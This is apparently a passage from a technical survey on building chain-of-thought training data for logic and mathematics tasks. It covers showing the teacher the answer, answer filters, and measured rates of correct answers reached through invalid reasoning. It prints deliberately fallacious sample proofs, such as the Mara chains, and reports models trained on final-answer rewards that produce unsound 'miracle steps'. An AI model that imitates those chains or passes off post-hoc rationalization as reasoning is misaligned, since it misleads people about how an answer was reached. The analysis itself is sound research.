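| CommonsenseQA | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the full method almost matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0 per cent after training on answers only. The hints raised the share of training problems with a usable chain from 69.7 to 86.7 per cent. On GSM8K, they supplied chains for only 0.5 per cent of the problems, so they can hardly have made much difference. The hints helped most at the start of training on addition, where one round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from below 1 to 32 per cent.

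None of these tasks is a logic task, but CommonsenseQA has the same weakness, since a guess is right one time in five. One of its questions asks where a man might be while he waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the label is "train station". The model wrote that the airport is a place where people can wait for flights, and that the answer is therefore the train station. In this version of the experiment, the training data included some hints, and the model had apparently learned that the hinted option is always right. The answer filter accepts the chain because its final answer matches the label. The filter accepts some invalid chains even when the teacher works unaided, but it rejects almost none once the teacher can copy the label.

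Sampling more chains at a higher temperature worked worse than giving hints. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, GPT-J more often reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the models trained on those chains were consistently weaker. On addition problems, the written steps eventually became meaningless.

### The CoT Collection and LogiCoT

Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, showed the model the label for every problem, on a far larger scale. They started from the 1,836 language tasks in the Flan Collection and sorted the ones they wanted into 26 groups by format. They wrote six to eight worked examples for each group. For each example, two people each wrote a chain and a third chose between them. OpenAI's Codex then generated 1.84 million chains for 1,060 tasks.

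In preliminary experiments, they found it "crucial" to put the label before the reasoning in the worked examples. They suspect this helps because the teacher then only has to explain the answer instead of solving the task. Putting the label first was not enough for arithmetic, where many of the chains were still poor and they had to add a filter.

They trained two sizes of Flan-T5, a model that had already learned from the Flan Collection. When the models wrote a chain before answering, the average score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 34.1 to 38.4 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.6 to 42.2 per cent for the 11-billion one. The logic tasks in that benchmark tell a more mixed story. These are the larger model's scores:

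| Task | Before training, with a chain | After training, with a chain | After training, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 51.6 | 65.6 | 59.2 |
| Who tells the truth | 52.8 | 57.0 | 51.6 |
| Formal fallacies | 54.4 | 51.2 | 55.2 |
| Ordering three objects | 66.4 | 55.4 | 75.0 |
| Ordering five objects | 51.2 | 48.2 | 54.4 |
| Ordering seven objects | 57.6 | 52.4 | 60.6 |

After training on 1.84 million chains, the model did worse with a chain on four of the six tasks than it had before training. On the ordering tasks, which ask for an object's position given clues about the others, it did 6 to 20 points better without a chain. It is unclear whether showing Codex the labels caused these results, because the comparison includes no student model trained on chains written without the labels.

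LogiCoT is closer to the subject because all its material concerns reasoning. Liu and colleagues collected 68,983 items from five datasets: FOLIO, ReClor, the Chinese version of LogiQA, LogicInference (written by a program), and EntailmentBank (school science questions with hand-built proofs). The task is to translate sentences into logical formulas in 13,206 items, to draw one-step conclusions in 23,943, and to work through a longer inference in 26,228. The other 5,606 are exam questions.

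GPT-4 often had more than the label to work from, because LogicInference and EntailmentBank come with reasoning steps. In one problem, Jessica plays a game if and only if it is cloudy, she plays if it is late, and if she plays then it is cloudy. The question is whether it follows that lateness does not imply cloudiness. The program's proof splits the "if and only if" into two conditionals, recombines them and splits them again to obtain "if Jessica plays, it is cloudy", which was already a premise. GPT-4 splits it only once, writes that one half repeats that premise, and concludes in one more step that if it is late, it is cloudy, so the answer is no. Rewriting a valid proof is much safer than finding reasons for a bare label, as GPT-4 had to do for the exam questions.

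Training LLaMA-7B on the collection raised its score on LogiEval, a group of eight logic datasets, from 20.2 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, from 31.8 to 43.3 per cent. Its score on ReClor rose from 15.8 to 57.6 per cent. Guessing among ReClor's four options would give 25 per cent, so the original model was probably failing to answer in the required format, and some of the gain must come from learning it. On AR-LSAT, a set of difficult puzzles with five options, the trained model scored 17.0 per cent, still below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

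The scoring used only the first token of each output, so these numbers don't measure the quality of the student's chains. Liu and colleagues print a few of these chains. In one, the student makes three sensible steps on an analytical puzzle, then adds several constraints that are not in the puzzle and picks the wrong option.

### Reasoning backwards from the label

Let $Q$ be the question with its premises, $A$ the answer and $R$ the reasoning chain. In answer-shown generation, the teacher draws the training chains from

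$$P(R \mid Q, A),$$

but the student has no answer to look at when someone uses it, so it has to draw from

$$P(R \mid Q).$$

An answer filter also favours chains that lead to $A$, but only within a limit. Suppose the teacher works unaided, writing chain $R$ with probability $P(R \mid Q)$ and then giving the correct answer with probability $P(A \mid Q, R)$. Among the chains that pass the filter, the share of $R$ is

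$$\frac{P(R \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, R)}{P(A \mid Q)} \;\le\; \frac{P(R \mid Q)}{P(A \mid Q)}.$$

If the teacher is right half the time, the filter can at most double the share of any chain, so an argument that the teacher would almost never write unaided stays rare. By Bayes' rule, an ideal reasoner that saw the label would produce the same distribution as the filtered chains. But a prompted language model that sees the label can regularly write chains that it would hardly ever write otherwise, including steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

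Here is how such a chain might look for the statement that Mara passed the theory test:

> Step 1. The statement is true, so Mara passed the theory test, and therefore she can read music (premise 2).
>
> Step 2. Mara is a violinist (premise 4) and all violinists can read music (premise 1), which agrees with step 1.
>
> Step 3. All the premises fit with Mara having passed, so the statement follows.
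>
> Answer: True

Step 1 assumes the conclusion. It also affirms the consequent by reading premise 2 backwards. Step 3 treats consistency with the premises as proof. The same argument would "prove" that Mara is in the choir, a statement labeled Unknown. If she is in the choir, she can read music, which is consistent with her being a violinist and with all the premises.

A valid proof can start from the goal without assuming it. To show that Mara passed, it is enough to show that she can read music (premise 2). To show that, it is enough to show that she is a violinist (premise 1), which premise 4 states. STaR gives the model hints so that it might work backwards like this.

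The bad chain is easy to catch because it opens with "the statement is true". A teacher model would leave those words out if it imitated worked examples that reason from the premises to the conclusion. It might instead produce the chain that puts Mara in the choir, which never mentions the label but reaches it through an invalid step.

Other chains written with the answer shown fail because they contain almost no information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, read 100 of GPT-3's explanations for StrategyQA and found that 42 per cent added no information to the question and 37 per cent did not justify the answer. They also print an explanation that someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries because the back is part of the body and is not a fruit.

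Their remedy makes the chain depend more on the answer. For each possible next token $t_i$, they compare its probability given the correct answer $a^*$ with its probability given a wrong or empty answer $a'$:

$$G(t_i \mid a^*) = \log\frac{P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt with its worked examples and $q$ is the question. The teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, picks the token with the highest sum of $G$ and the ordinary log-probability. "The back is part of the body" is about as likely whatever the answer, so $G$ adds almost nothing to its score. When the comparison used a wrong answer, human judges found that 63 per cent of the explanations supported the answer, against 48 per cent with ordinary decoding. The judges agreed with one another only moderately. The student models were about as accurate as before, and their answers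 followed their explanations more closely.

In a logic dataset, adding new information would be an error because a proof may use only the premises. Supporting the answer is also a weaker requirement than validity. For example, the claim that Mara is in the choir strongly supports the answer "True", whether or not it follows from the premises.

### Measuring how much a chain depends on the answer

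Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, study the opposite problem, chains that depend too much on the answer. Their questions are requests made to chatbots on the website LMArena, and each "answer" is a full written response from Qwen3-Max. None of this is logic data, which limits how far their measures apply to logic tasks.

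Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the chain:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \operatorname{idf}(w)\,\min\big(\operatorname{tf}_R(w), \operatorname{tf}_A(w)\big)}{\sum_{w} \operatorname{idf}(w)\,\operatorname{tf}_A(w)}$$

The sums run over the content words $w$ of the answer that are not in the question. The terms $\operatorname{tf}_R(w)$ and $\operatorname{tf}_A(w)$ are the counts of $w$ in the chain and in the answer, and $\operatorname{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight.

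Trajectory anchoring measures how much surer the teacher is of each next token because it can see the answer:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. After "Mara can read music, so", a teacher without the label may spread its probability over several continuations, while a teacher given the label "True" may put almost all of it on "she passed".

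Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the answer is to predict once the chain is available:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer, and the clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the average is −2 without the chain and −1 with it, the score is 0.5.

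Only trajectory anchoring carries over well to True-or-False problems. When the question lists the possible labels, the answer adds no new words, so lexical anchoring is zero by definition. Probabilistic anchoring should be high for a good proof, because a valid derivation makes the label nearly certain. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning will make an answer somewhat more predictable, which in logic is the purpose of the chain.

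They used the measures to test the popular precaution of telling the teacher not to reveal the answer until the end. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 wrote chains under four sets of instructions. The scores are relative to reference texts, which range from chains written without the answer at the low end to copies of the answer at the high end.

| Instruction to the teacher | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
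|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Also hide it until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Also hide it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the teacher to hide the answer removed a few of the answer's words from the chain but made the choice of tokens depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding from psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more often. In their explanation, the teacher has to keep checking each token against the answer to avoid revealing it, so the answer influences the whole chain. The scores fit that explanation, but they don't measure what happens inside the model.

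The skeleton method gives the teacher something else to follow. The teacher first writes an outline in which each step has one of eight tags (planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtracking, reflection or branching) and a short description without specific results. It then writes the full chain from the outline, with the answer still visible. For Mara, the outline might be:

The planning step is to find what the premises imply about this person. The first inference step applies a general rule to her, and the second applies another rule to the result. The evaluation step then compares the final result with the statement.

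Teachers sometimes omitted the tags or leaked the answer into the outline, so Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to write good outlines. In the main experiment, they had Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 write chains for 100,000 requests and trained several smaller models on those chains. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard contains open-ended requests, MultiChallenge tests long conversations, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

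| Chains used for training | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Explain the answer | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Also hide it, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeletons helped on every test, but every version of the data generated with the answer shown still made the student model worse at mathematics. The best version recovered less than a third of the decline. Some of the decline may come from training on chat requests, which contain little competition mathematics.

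In a smaller experiment by Peng and colleagues with 16,000 requests, simply showing the teacher the stored answer worked slightly worse than not showing it. A student trained on chains written without the answer scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, and one trained on chains written with the answer shown scored 44.0. Without the answer, having the teacher write three chains and choose the best raised the score to 46.7. Skeletons gave 48.2, and skeletons from the fine-tuned teacher gave 55.1.

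Whether skeletons would help with logic data is an open question. An outline specifies what kind of step comes next but doesn't ensure that the step is correct. The outline above fits both the correct solution and the incorrect one that puts Mara in the choir, since both apply one rule after another.

### Effects on the steps and on the student

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of whether models reason better when the prompt includes the correct answer. The study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4-nano and o4-mini), Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with and without the answer.

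The first test was PRMBench, a benchmark built from mathematics problems, in which a model reads a solution and finds the wrong steps. The study used 200 items from each of three groups: redundant steps, unsound steps and a group that includes missing conditions. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, showing the model the correct answer made no statistically significant difference. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on redundant steps, where the effect was tiny. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if the answer has no effect.

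In the second test, the models wrote the chains themselves, for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and a set of automatic measures called ROSCOE scored them. On CosmosQA, a reading test about everyday situations, showing the answer raised the scores of all four models. This is because ROSCOE compares each chain with a text that contains the correct option, so a model scores higher by repeating the answer it was shown. On GSM8K, showing the answer slightly lowered the scores of all four models. On eSNLI, the closest of the four datasets to logic, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and showing the answer had no consistent effect.

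Ling and colleagues conclude that not knowing the answer is not what causes flawed steps, and they then build a method that merges the steps several chains share. Their pilot supports a narrower claim, because PRMBench tests whether a model can find errors, which is a different skill from writing a proof, and ROSCOE doesn't establish that any step is valid. They also gave the model the answer to every problem, whereas a developer mainly needs to do this for problems the teacher gets wrong. Above all, nobody trained a student on the chains, so the pilot cannot show whether giving the answer makes them better or worse training data.

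In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) did train students, though only in mathematics and with a much bigger hint. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write reasoning chains for competition problems, either unaided or with a full correct solution in the prompt, and kept 800 correct responses of each kind. They then trained the same model on one set or the other. On AIME 2024, it scored 54.8 per cent before training, 51.0 after training on the unaided chains and 20.2 after training on the chains written with the solution in view. On MATH500, an easier test, the scores were 92.2, 90.9 and 65.5.

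Every response in both sets had the correct answer, so the difference came from how the reasoning was written. In a test on 100 problems, showing the model the solution cut the average response from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and the average number of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" from 182.5 to 8.8. A teacher model that already has the solution doesn't express doubt or try other approaches. A student model trained on its responses stops doing these things too, although it still needs them to solve problems.

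A logic label reveals far less than a solution. A label drawn from three equally common options carries $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of information, and a True or False label carries one bit. Kim, Luo and colleagues also tried a smaller hint, a solution of about 640 tokens with the long reasoning cut out. The responses stayed almost as long and hesitant as the unaided ones, while the share of correct answers rose from 30 to 78 per cent. A one-word label might therefore harm the style of a chain less, but it gives the teacher less help finding a valid one.

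Later studies used a related method called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a chain and a teacher that may have seen the solution supplies target probabilities for each token. These experiments also concern mathematics or general reasoning. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and showing the teacher the solution lowered the student's average score from 53.6 to 51.2 per cent. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that the solution changed the teacher's probabilities in all 12 settings, but that a larger change did not reliably mean a larger gain. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), students learned more from a teacher that had seen the solution to an unrelated problem than from one that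 had seen the correct answer to the problem at hand.

One proposed fix is to measure the shortcut's effect and subtract it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a version in which a second teacher sees the answer but not the problem. That teacher's predictions must come from the answer alone, so the method removes their contribution from the training signal.

A simpler check is to hide the answer and see whether the chain still leads to it. *Recon* (2026) does this for chains that explain people's choices. A model is given the situation and the chain, but not the choice, and the chains that best let it recover the choice go into the training set. In a logic dataset, this check would remove the train-station chain and others that don't lead to their answers, but it would miss the chain that puts Mara in the choir, because that chain does lead a reader to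 "True".

For logic data, it makes sense to follow STaR's order and let the teacher try each problem unaided first. The dataset should mark the chains that needed the label, so that the developer can check them more strictly or train a student without them for comparison. The developer should also check problems that the teacher keeps getting "wrong" before showing it the label, because the label itself may be wrong, and a teacher that sees a wrong label will usually find reasons for it instead of disagreeing as it would unaided. Wang, Wang and colleagues used this deliberately in SCOTT, where the teacher wrote explanations for wrong answers as extra training material.

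## Filtering by the final answer and the invalid steps that remain

Once the teacher has written its chains, an answer filter selects the ones that the student will train on. The filter is a short program that does the following for each problem:

1. Take the $k$ chains that the teacher sampled.
2. Find the answer line in each chain, and discard any chain without a readable answer.
3. Keep the chains whose answer equals the label.
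4. Remove duplicates, such as chains that differ only in spacing or capital letters.

The filter catches an invalid chain only if the chain also ends in the wrong answer.

### The share of invalid chains after filtering

Suppose the teacher writes a fully valid chain with probability $p$. If the label is correct, a valid chain always passes the filter. An invalid chain passes only if it happens to end in the label, which it does with probability $c$. Of all the sampled chains, a share $p$ is valid and passes, and a share $(1-p)c$ is invalid and passes. The invalid share of the kept data is therefore

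$$q = \frac{(1-p)\,c}{p + (1-p)\,c}.$$

The following numbers are illustrative. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 True-or-False chains are valid and half of the rest reach the right answer by luck. This means $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, so 25 per cent of the chains that pass the filter are invalid. With four answer options and $c = 0.25$, the share drops to 14 per cent.

A hard True-or-False problem might have $p = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$, which makes the invalid share 90 per cent. A single chain for this problem passes the filter with probability 0.525, so at least one of six passes with probability $1 - 0.475^6$, or 99 per cent. The problem is therefore almost certain to enter the training set, but the probability that any of the six chains is valid is only 26 per cent.

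Before filtering, there are $(1-p)/p$ invalid chains for every valid one, and the filter multiplies this ratio by $c$. The table gives the invalid share for several cases. The last column is for a Knights and Knaves puzzle with eight people, assuming invalid chains end in a random assignment of roles.

| Valid before filtering ($p$) | $c = 1/2$ | $c = 1/3$ | $c = 1/4$ | $c = 1/256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
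| 90% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 25% | 18% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 54% | 44% | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 83% | 7% |

This is why True-or-False logic tasks suffer more than tasks with numerical answers, though checking a numerical answer is also less reliable than blind guessing would suggest. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on a model that solves school mathematics problems written by a program. The model gave a correct answer with a valid chain for 98.3 per cent of problems with 15 operations, 77.0 per cent with 20 and 39.7 per cent with 23. Of its correct answers, 0.5, 7.5 and 31.6 per cent had invalid chains. Solving the formula for $c$, the probability that an invalid chain reaches the right answer, gives 0.29, 0.27 and 0.30. This probability was about the same at all three lengths, so the correct answers became less trustworthy because valid chains became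 rarer. A random number would be correct much less often, so many of the faults probably did not change the answer.

A developer doesn't observe $p$ or $c$, but does observe the pass rate $a = p + (1-p)c$. Substituting it into the formula gives

$$q = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{(1-c)\,a},$$

which for $c = 1/2$ is simply $(1-a)/a$. If 80 per cent of a teacher's True-or-False chains pass, about 25 per cent of the kept ones are invalid. If 60 per cent pass, the figure is 67 per cent. This takes one division and no reading, so it makes a good first check on any filtered dataset, though it is only as good as the guess at $c$.

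Two common practices can raise the share of invalid chains in the data. The first is keeping at most one chain per problem, which many developers do so that easy problems don't dominate. Suppose half the problems are easy ($p = 0.95$) and half are hard ($p = 0.05$), with $c = 0.5$. If the developer keeps every passing chain, 33 per cent of them are invalid. If the developer keeps one per problem from six samples, the figure rises to 46 per cent, because hard problems now supply about half the data. The second practice is removing duplicates, which can raise the invalid share because valid proofs of a short problem tend to look alike, while invalid ones vary more. If four of six kept chains are the same valid proof and the other two are different invalid ones, removing duplicates raises the invalid share from a third to two thirds.

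All these figures assume that the samples are independent and the label is correct. If the label is wrong and the premises are consistent, no valid chain can match it, so every chain that the filter keeps is invalid. Labels are sometimes wrong. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) list seven FOLIO problems with annotation errors, which they noticed while investigating why their own checks had failed.

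### What the surviving flaws look like

The problem about Mara has four premises: all violinists can read music, everyone who can read music passed the theory test, all choir members can read music, and Mara is a violinist. Each of the following fragments could appear in a chain that ends in the correct answer, True.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Fallacy | Mara can read music and all choir members can read music, so Mara is in the choir. |
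| Invented premise | Mara plays in an orchestra, and orchestras only take people who passed the test. |
| Skipped step | Mara is a violinist (premise 4), so she passed the test. |
| Contradiction | Mara cannot read music. She can read music, so she passed the test. |
| Circularity | Suppose Mara passed the test. Then she did not fail it, so she passed. |
| Unrelated conclusion | All choir members passed the test. The answer is True. |

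A fallacy uses real premises in a pattern that doesn't guarantee the conclusion. When a step uses an invented premise, the inference may still be valid, so someone who checks only the form of the argument will miss the invented premise.

Circular reasoning is hard to find by checking one step at a time. "She did not fail" follows from "she passed", and "she passed" follows from "she did not fail". The chain fails because it never derives its opening assumption from the premises, and finding that fault requires tracing every statement back to them.

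In the last example, the statement about choir members is true and proved, but it is irrelevant to a violinist. Zheng and colleagues found a real case in a ProofWriter problem, where GPT-3.5 had to judge the statement "Fiona is not big". It argued that Anne is big and then gave the right answer. In another of their examples, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had to show that Sally belongs to a made-up category. It added that Sally is a "gorpus", which the premises did not establish, and built a tidy proof on that claim.

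Whether skipping a step counts as a flaw depends on which statements the inference may use. Premise 4 alone doesn't imply that Mara passed, but all four premises together do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, check each step against the premises it cites, so they would reject the step from premise 4 to Mara passing for insufficient premises. Zheng and colleagues check each step against all the premises, so they would accept it.

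The second rule is much more lenient than it sounds because it checks only whether a statement follows from the premises, not whether the chain's stated reason supports it. In the flawed solution that puts Mara in the choir, "Mara is in the choir" fails the check, but "so Mara passed" succeeds because the premises prove it in another way. Every step in the circular example would pass.

Some steps are valid but useless, and a developer should count them separately. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, define the difference for a solver. Their problems have general rules $\Gamma_{\mathrm{dom}}$, such as that each house in a puzzle has exactly one color, and specific clues $\mathcal{C}$. A step is contradictory if adding it to the rules, the clues and the accepted earlier steps makes them inconsistent. A valid step may still contribute nothing:

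- It is tautological if the general rules alone imply it, as with "Mara either sings in the choir or does not".
- It repeats a clue if it is equivalent to one of them.
- It repeats earlier work if the general rules and the previous steps already imply it, without any further use of the clues.

Ali and colleagues call a valid step novel if none of these applies. A novel step can still be irrelevant, as "All choir members passed the theory test" would be in Mara's problem.

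Published error rates do not always keep useless steps apart from invalid ones. PRMBench, which Ling and colleagues used, counts both as errors.

### Measured rates on logic problems

PrOntoQA's sentences are built from a small grammar, so a program can turn each sentence of a reasoning chain back into a formula and test whether that formula follows from earlier ones. Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of up to 400 problems each, giving GPT-3 models eight worked examples with each new problem.

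The best model, text-davinci-002, got most single steps right. On problems that needed five inferences about invented creatures, 5.9 per cent of its steps were invalid. If errors are independent, about 26 per cent of five-step chains would contain at least one. However, the model more often left the correct proof by taking a valid but unhelpful step. In the paper's example, the model has to decide whether Alex is hot, and it correctly derives that Alex is a "dumpus". One premise is that no dumpus is hot, so one more step would finish the proof. Instead, the model derives other categories that Alex belongs to, runs out of premises, invents the rule that "numpuses are jompuses", and ends with "Alex is feisty. True".

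The label in that example was False, so a filter would have dropped the chain. If the question had been whether Alex is not hot, the same ending would have passed. A useless step is harmless in itself but can lead to an invalid one, because a model that reaches a dead end still has to write an answer.

Saparov and He concluded from their 48 experiments that answer accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning ability. That conclusion is about averages, and two models can rank in the same order by answers and by proofs while a fair number of individual correct answers rest on bad steps. Sampling more chains didn't help much. On 100 of the hardest problems, drawing 40 chains and choosing the most probable line of reasoning produced correct proofs 56 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for a single chain. On the problems it got wrong, the model assigned higher probability to the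 incorrect proof than to the correct one.

These models are now history. Zheng and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten newer ones, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. The models wrote few-shot chains for 384 problems from a variant of PrOntoQA, 344 from ProofWriter and 355 from FOLIO, making 10,830 chains. GPT-4o then translated each chain into first-order logic, and the theorem prover Vampire tested each step. The chains with correct answers fall into four groups:

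| | The correct steps prove the answer | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| All steps correct | Sound chain | Incomplete or unrelated argument |
| Some steps incorrect | Sound once the bad steps are removed | Correct by luck |

On the PrOntoQA problems, more than 96 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's chains were sound. General models such as Llama-3.1-8B often had similar answer accuracy without valid proofs. Even the reasoning models wrote some ProofWriter chains that were incomplete or reached the right answer by luck. The checking method probably undercounts invalid reasoning on ProofWriter, since it accepts any step that can be derived from the premises. On FOLIO it may overcount, because it marks a step as wrong if the step relies on common knowledge that the premises leave out. It also could not evaluate 32 per cent of the FOLIO chains, nearly always because of translation problems.

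Wu and colleagues tested models from 2025 on 900 longer problems, with an average proof depth of six steps. Each problem's conclusion follows from its premises and has between 2 and 19 different proofs, and the models had to write as many as they could. A language model translated the proofs, and the solver Prover9 checked them. The verdicts matched those of human experts on about 95 per cent of proofs.

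| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Share of written proofs that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 58.3% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 9.7% |

This is closer to answer-shown generation than to ordinary sampling, because the models knew that the conclusion was provable. An answer filter would reject nothing here, since every proof ends in the given conclusion, and the share of invalid proofs would remain 10 per cent for the best model and 90 per cent for the worst. A developer who asks for one proof should expect fewer invalid proofs, because asking for many pushes a model into weaker attempts. The types of error carry over more easily than these rates. The models seldom misread the premises. They mostly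 drew conclusions that didn't follow or cited too few premises, and Wu and colleagues observed them inventing intermediate results to connect the premises to the goal.

### Measured rates in mathematics

Papers use different names for the share of correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "false positive rate", while *CausalOPD* (2026), which covers medical, legal and industrial cases, calls it the "right-label-wrong-reasoning" rate. Their definitions also differ, which affects the rates. The mathematics study let annotators ignore small errors that didn't affect the answer. The *CausalOPD* rate includes only confirmed violations, but a stricter version also includes steps whose validity nobody could settle.

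In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions with correct answers but unsound reasoning from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with a reward for the final answer alone. Human annotators sorted the flaws into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. Another 22 cases were numerical coincidences, similar to cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases the model inferred a general rule from a few examples, and in 18 it made a convenient assumption that happened to be true. Another 15 had errors that did not affect the answer.

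The remaining 21 cases were "miracle steps", in which a confused derivation suddenly produces the correct result. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of those with other flaws. They think memorized training data probably contributed to the miracle steps, because the answers were too varied to guess. A memorized answer greatly raises $c$ in the formula, and a wide range of possible answers no longer protects the data. Public logic datasets carry the same risk if the teacher model was trained on their labels.

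They then tested stronger models on 32 questions. The Qwen3 model had attempted each one 32 times and reached the correct answer at least once, but never through sound reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers | With unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

A shortcut can produce the right answer to all of these questions, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions, where they should be lower. With 29 answers, GPT-5's underlying rate on the shortcut questions could plausibly be between about 5 and 31 per cent. The table does show that strong models still do this when a shortcut is available.

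More samples don't solve the problem in mathematics either. With 1,024 attempts at each question in the 2024 AIME competition, the Qwen3 model reached a correct answer at least once on 57.9 per cent of the questions, but it found a sound solution to only 26.7 per cent. More than half of the questions with a correct answer therefore had no sound solution in any attempt, yet an answer filter would have kept reasoning chains for all of them as training data.

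### Choosing problems that suit the filter

A developer can reduce the invalid share before sampling anything by choosing problems with a low $c$. Adding answer options helps most when the teacher is at least moderately good. In the table of illustrative values, going from two options to four lowers the invalid share from 25 to 14 per cent when $p$ is 0.6, but only from 90 to 83 per cent when $p$ is 0.05. Asking for a structured answer, such as every role in a Knights and Knaves puzzle or every cell in a grid puzzle, helps much more. But the $c$ of 1/256 for eight people is too low, because an invalid chain often gets most of the people right. If a chain works out six of them properly and guesses the other two, its answer is correct one time in four.

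Balanced labels matter because teachers don't guess True and False equally often. Zheng and colleagues noticed that models often answer False when they are uncertain. Suppose a teacher with $p = 0.6$ always does this. Its invalid chains all fail the filter on problems labelled True and all pass on problems labelled False, where they make up 40 per cent of the kept chains. Across all problems, the invalid share of kept chains is 25 per cent with equal numbers of both labels and 35 per cent with 80 per cent False labels. The PrOntoQA variant in their study has only True labels, so a teacher that always answers True when uncertain would pass the filter every time.

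When Unknown is one of three labels, a teacher model may choose it too readily. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) tested models on 600 program-written problems of increasing difficulty. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 89 per cent of the provable or refutable problems that needed one to three steps, but only 10 per cent of those that needed 13 or more. It typically reported that a premise was missing when the text contained it. On undecidable problems, accuracy was 97 to 99 per cent across the models tested. A teacher that gives up easily therefore scores very well on Unknown problems, and its chains pass the filter even if they report only a failure to find a proof, without showing that none exists. Chains for this label deserve a closer look than their pass rate suggests. The weakness depends on the teacher, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash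 made no mistakes on the provable and refutable problems at any length.

Even balanced labels don't help if the wording of the statements reveals them. In ProofWriter's test set, 96 per cent of the statements that contradict the premises contain a negation, compared with 7 per cent of those that follow from them. Juran and colleagues calculate that a rule that checks only for a negation has an average accuracy of 94.5 per cent across the two labels. If a teacher uses this rule whenever its reasoning fails, $c$ is about 0.945. With $p = 0.6$, the filter then lowers the invalid share only from 40 to 39 per cent.

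Saparov and He found a similar cue while building PrOntoQA. In an early version, a question about whether Sally is a vertebrate always came with exactly one sentence about vertebrates, either "every ... is a vertebrate" or "every ... is not a vertebrate". Whether that sentence contained "not" revealed the answer, and text-davinci-002 predicted the label almost perfectly. They fixed this by adding a distractor sentence with the opposite property, such as "every insect is not a vertebrate", at a random place in the text.

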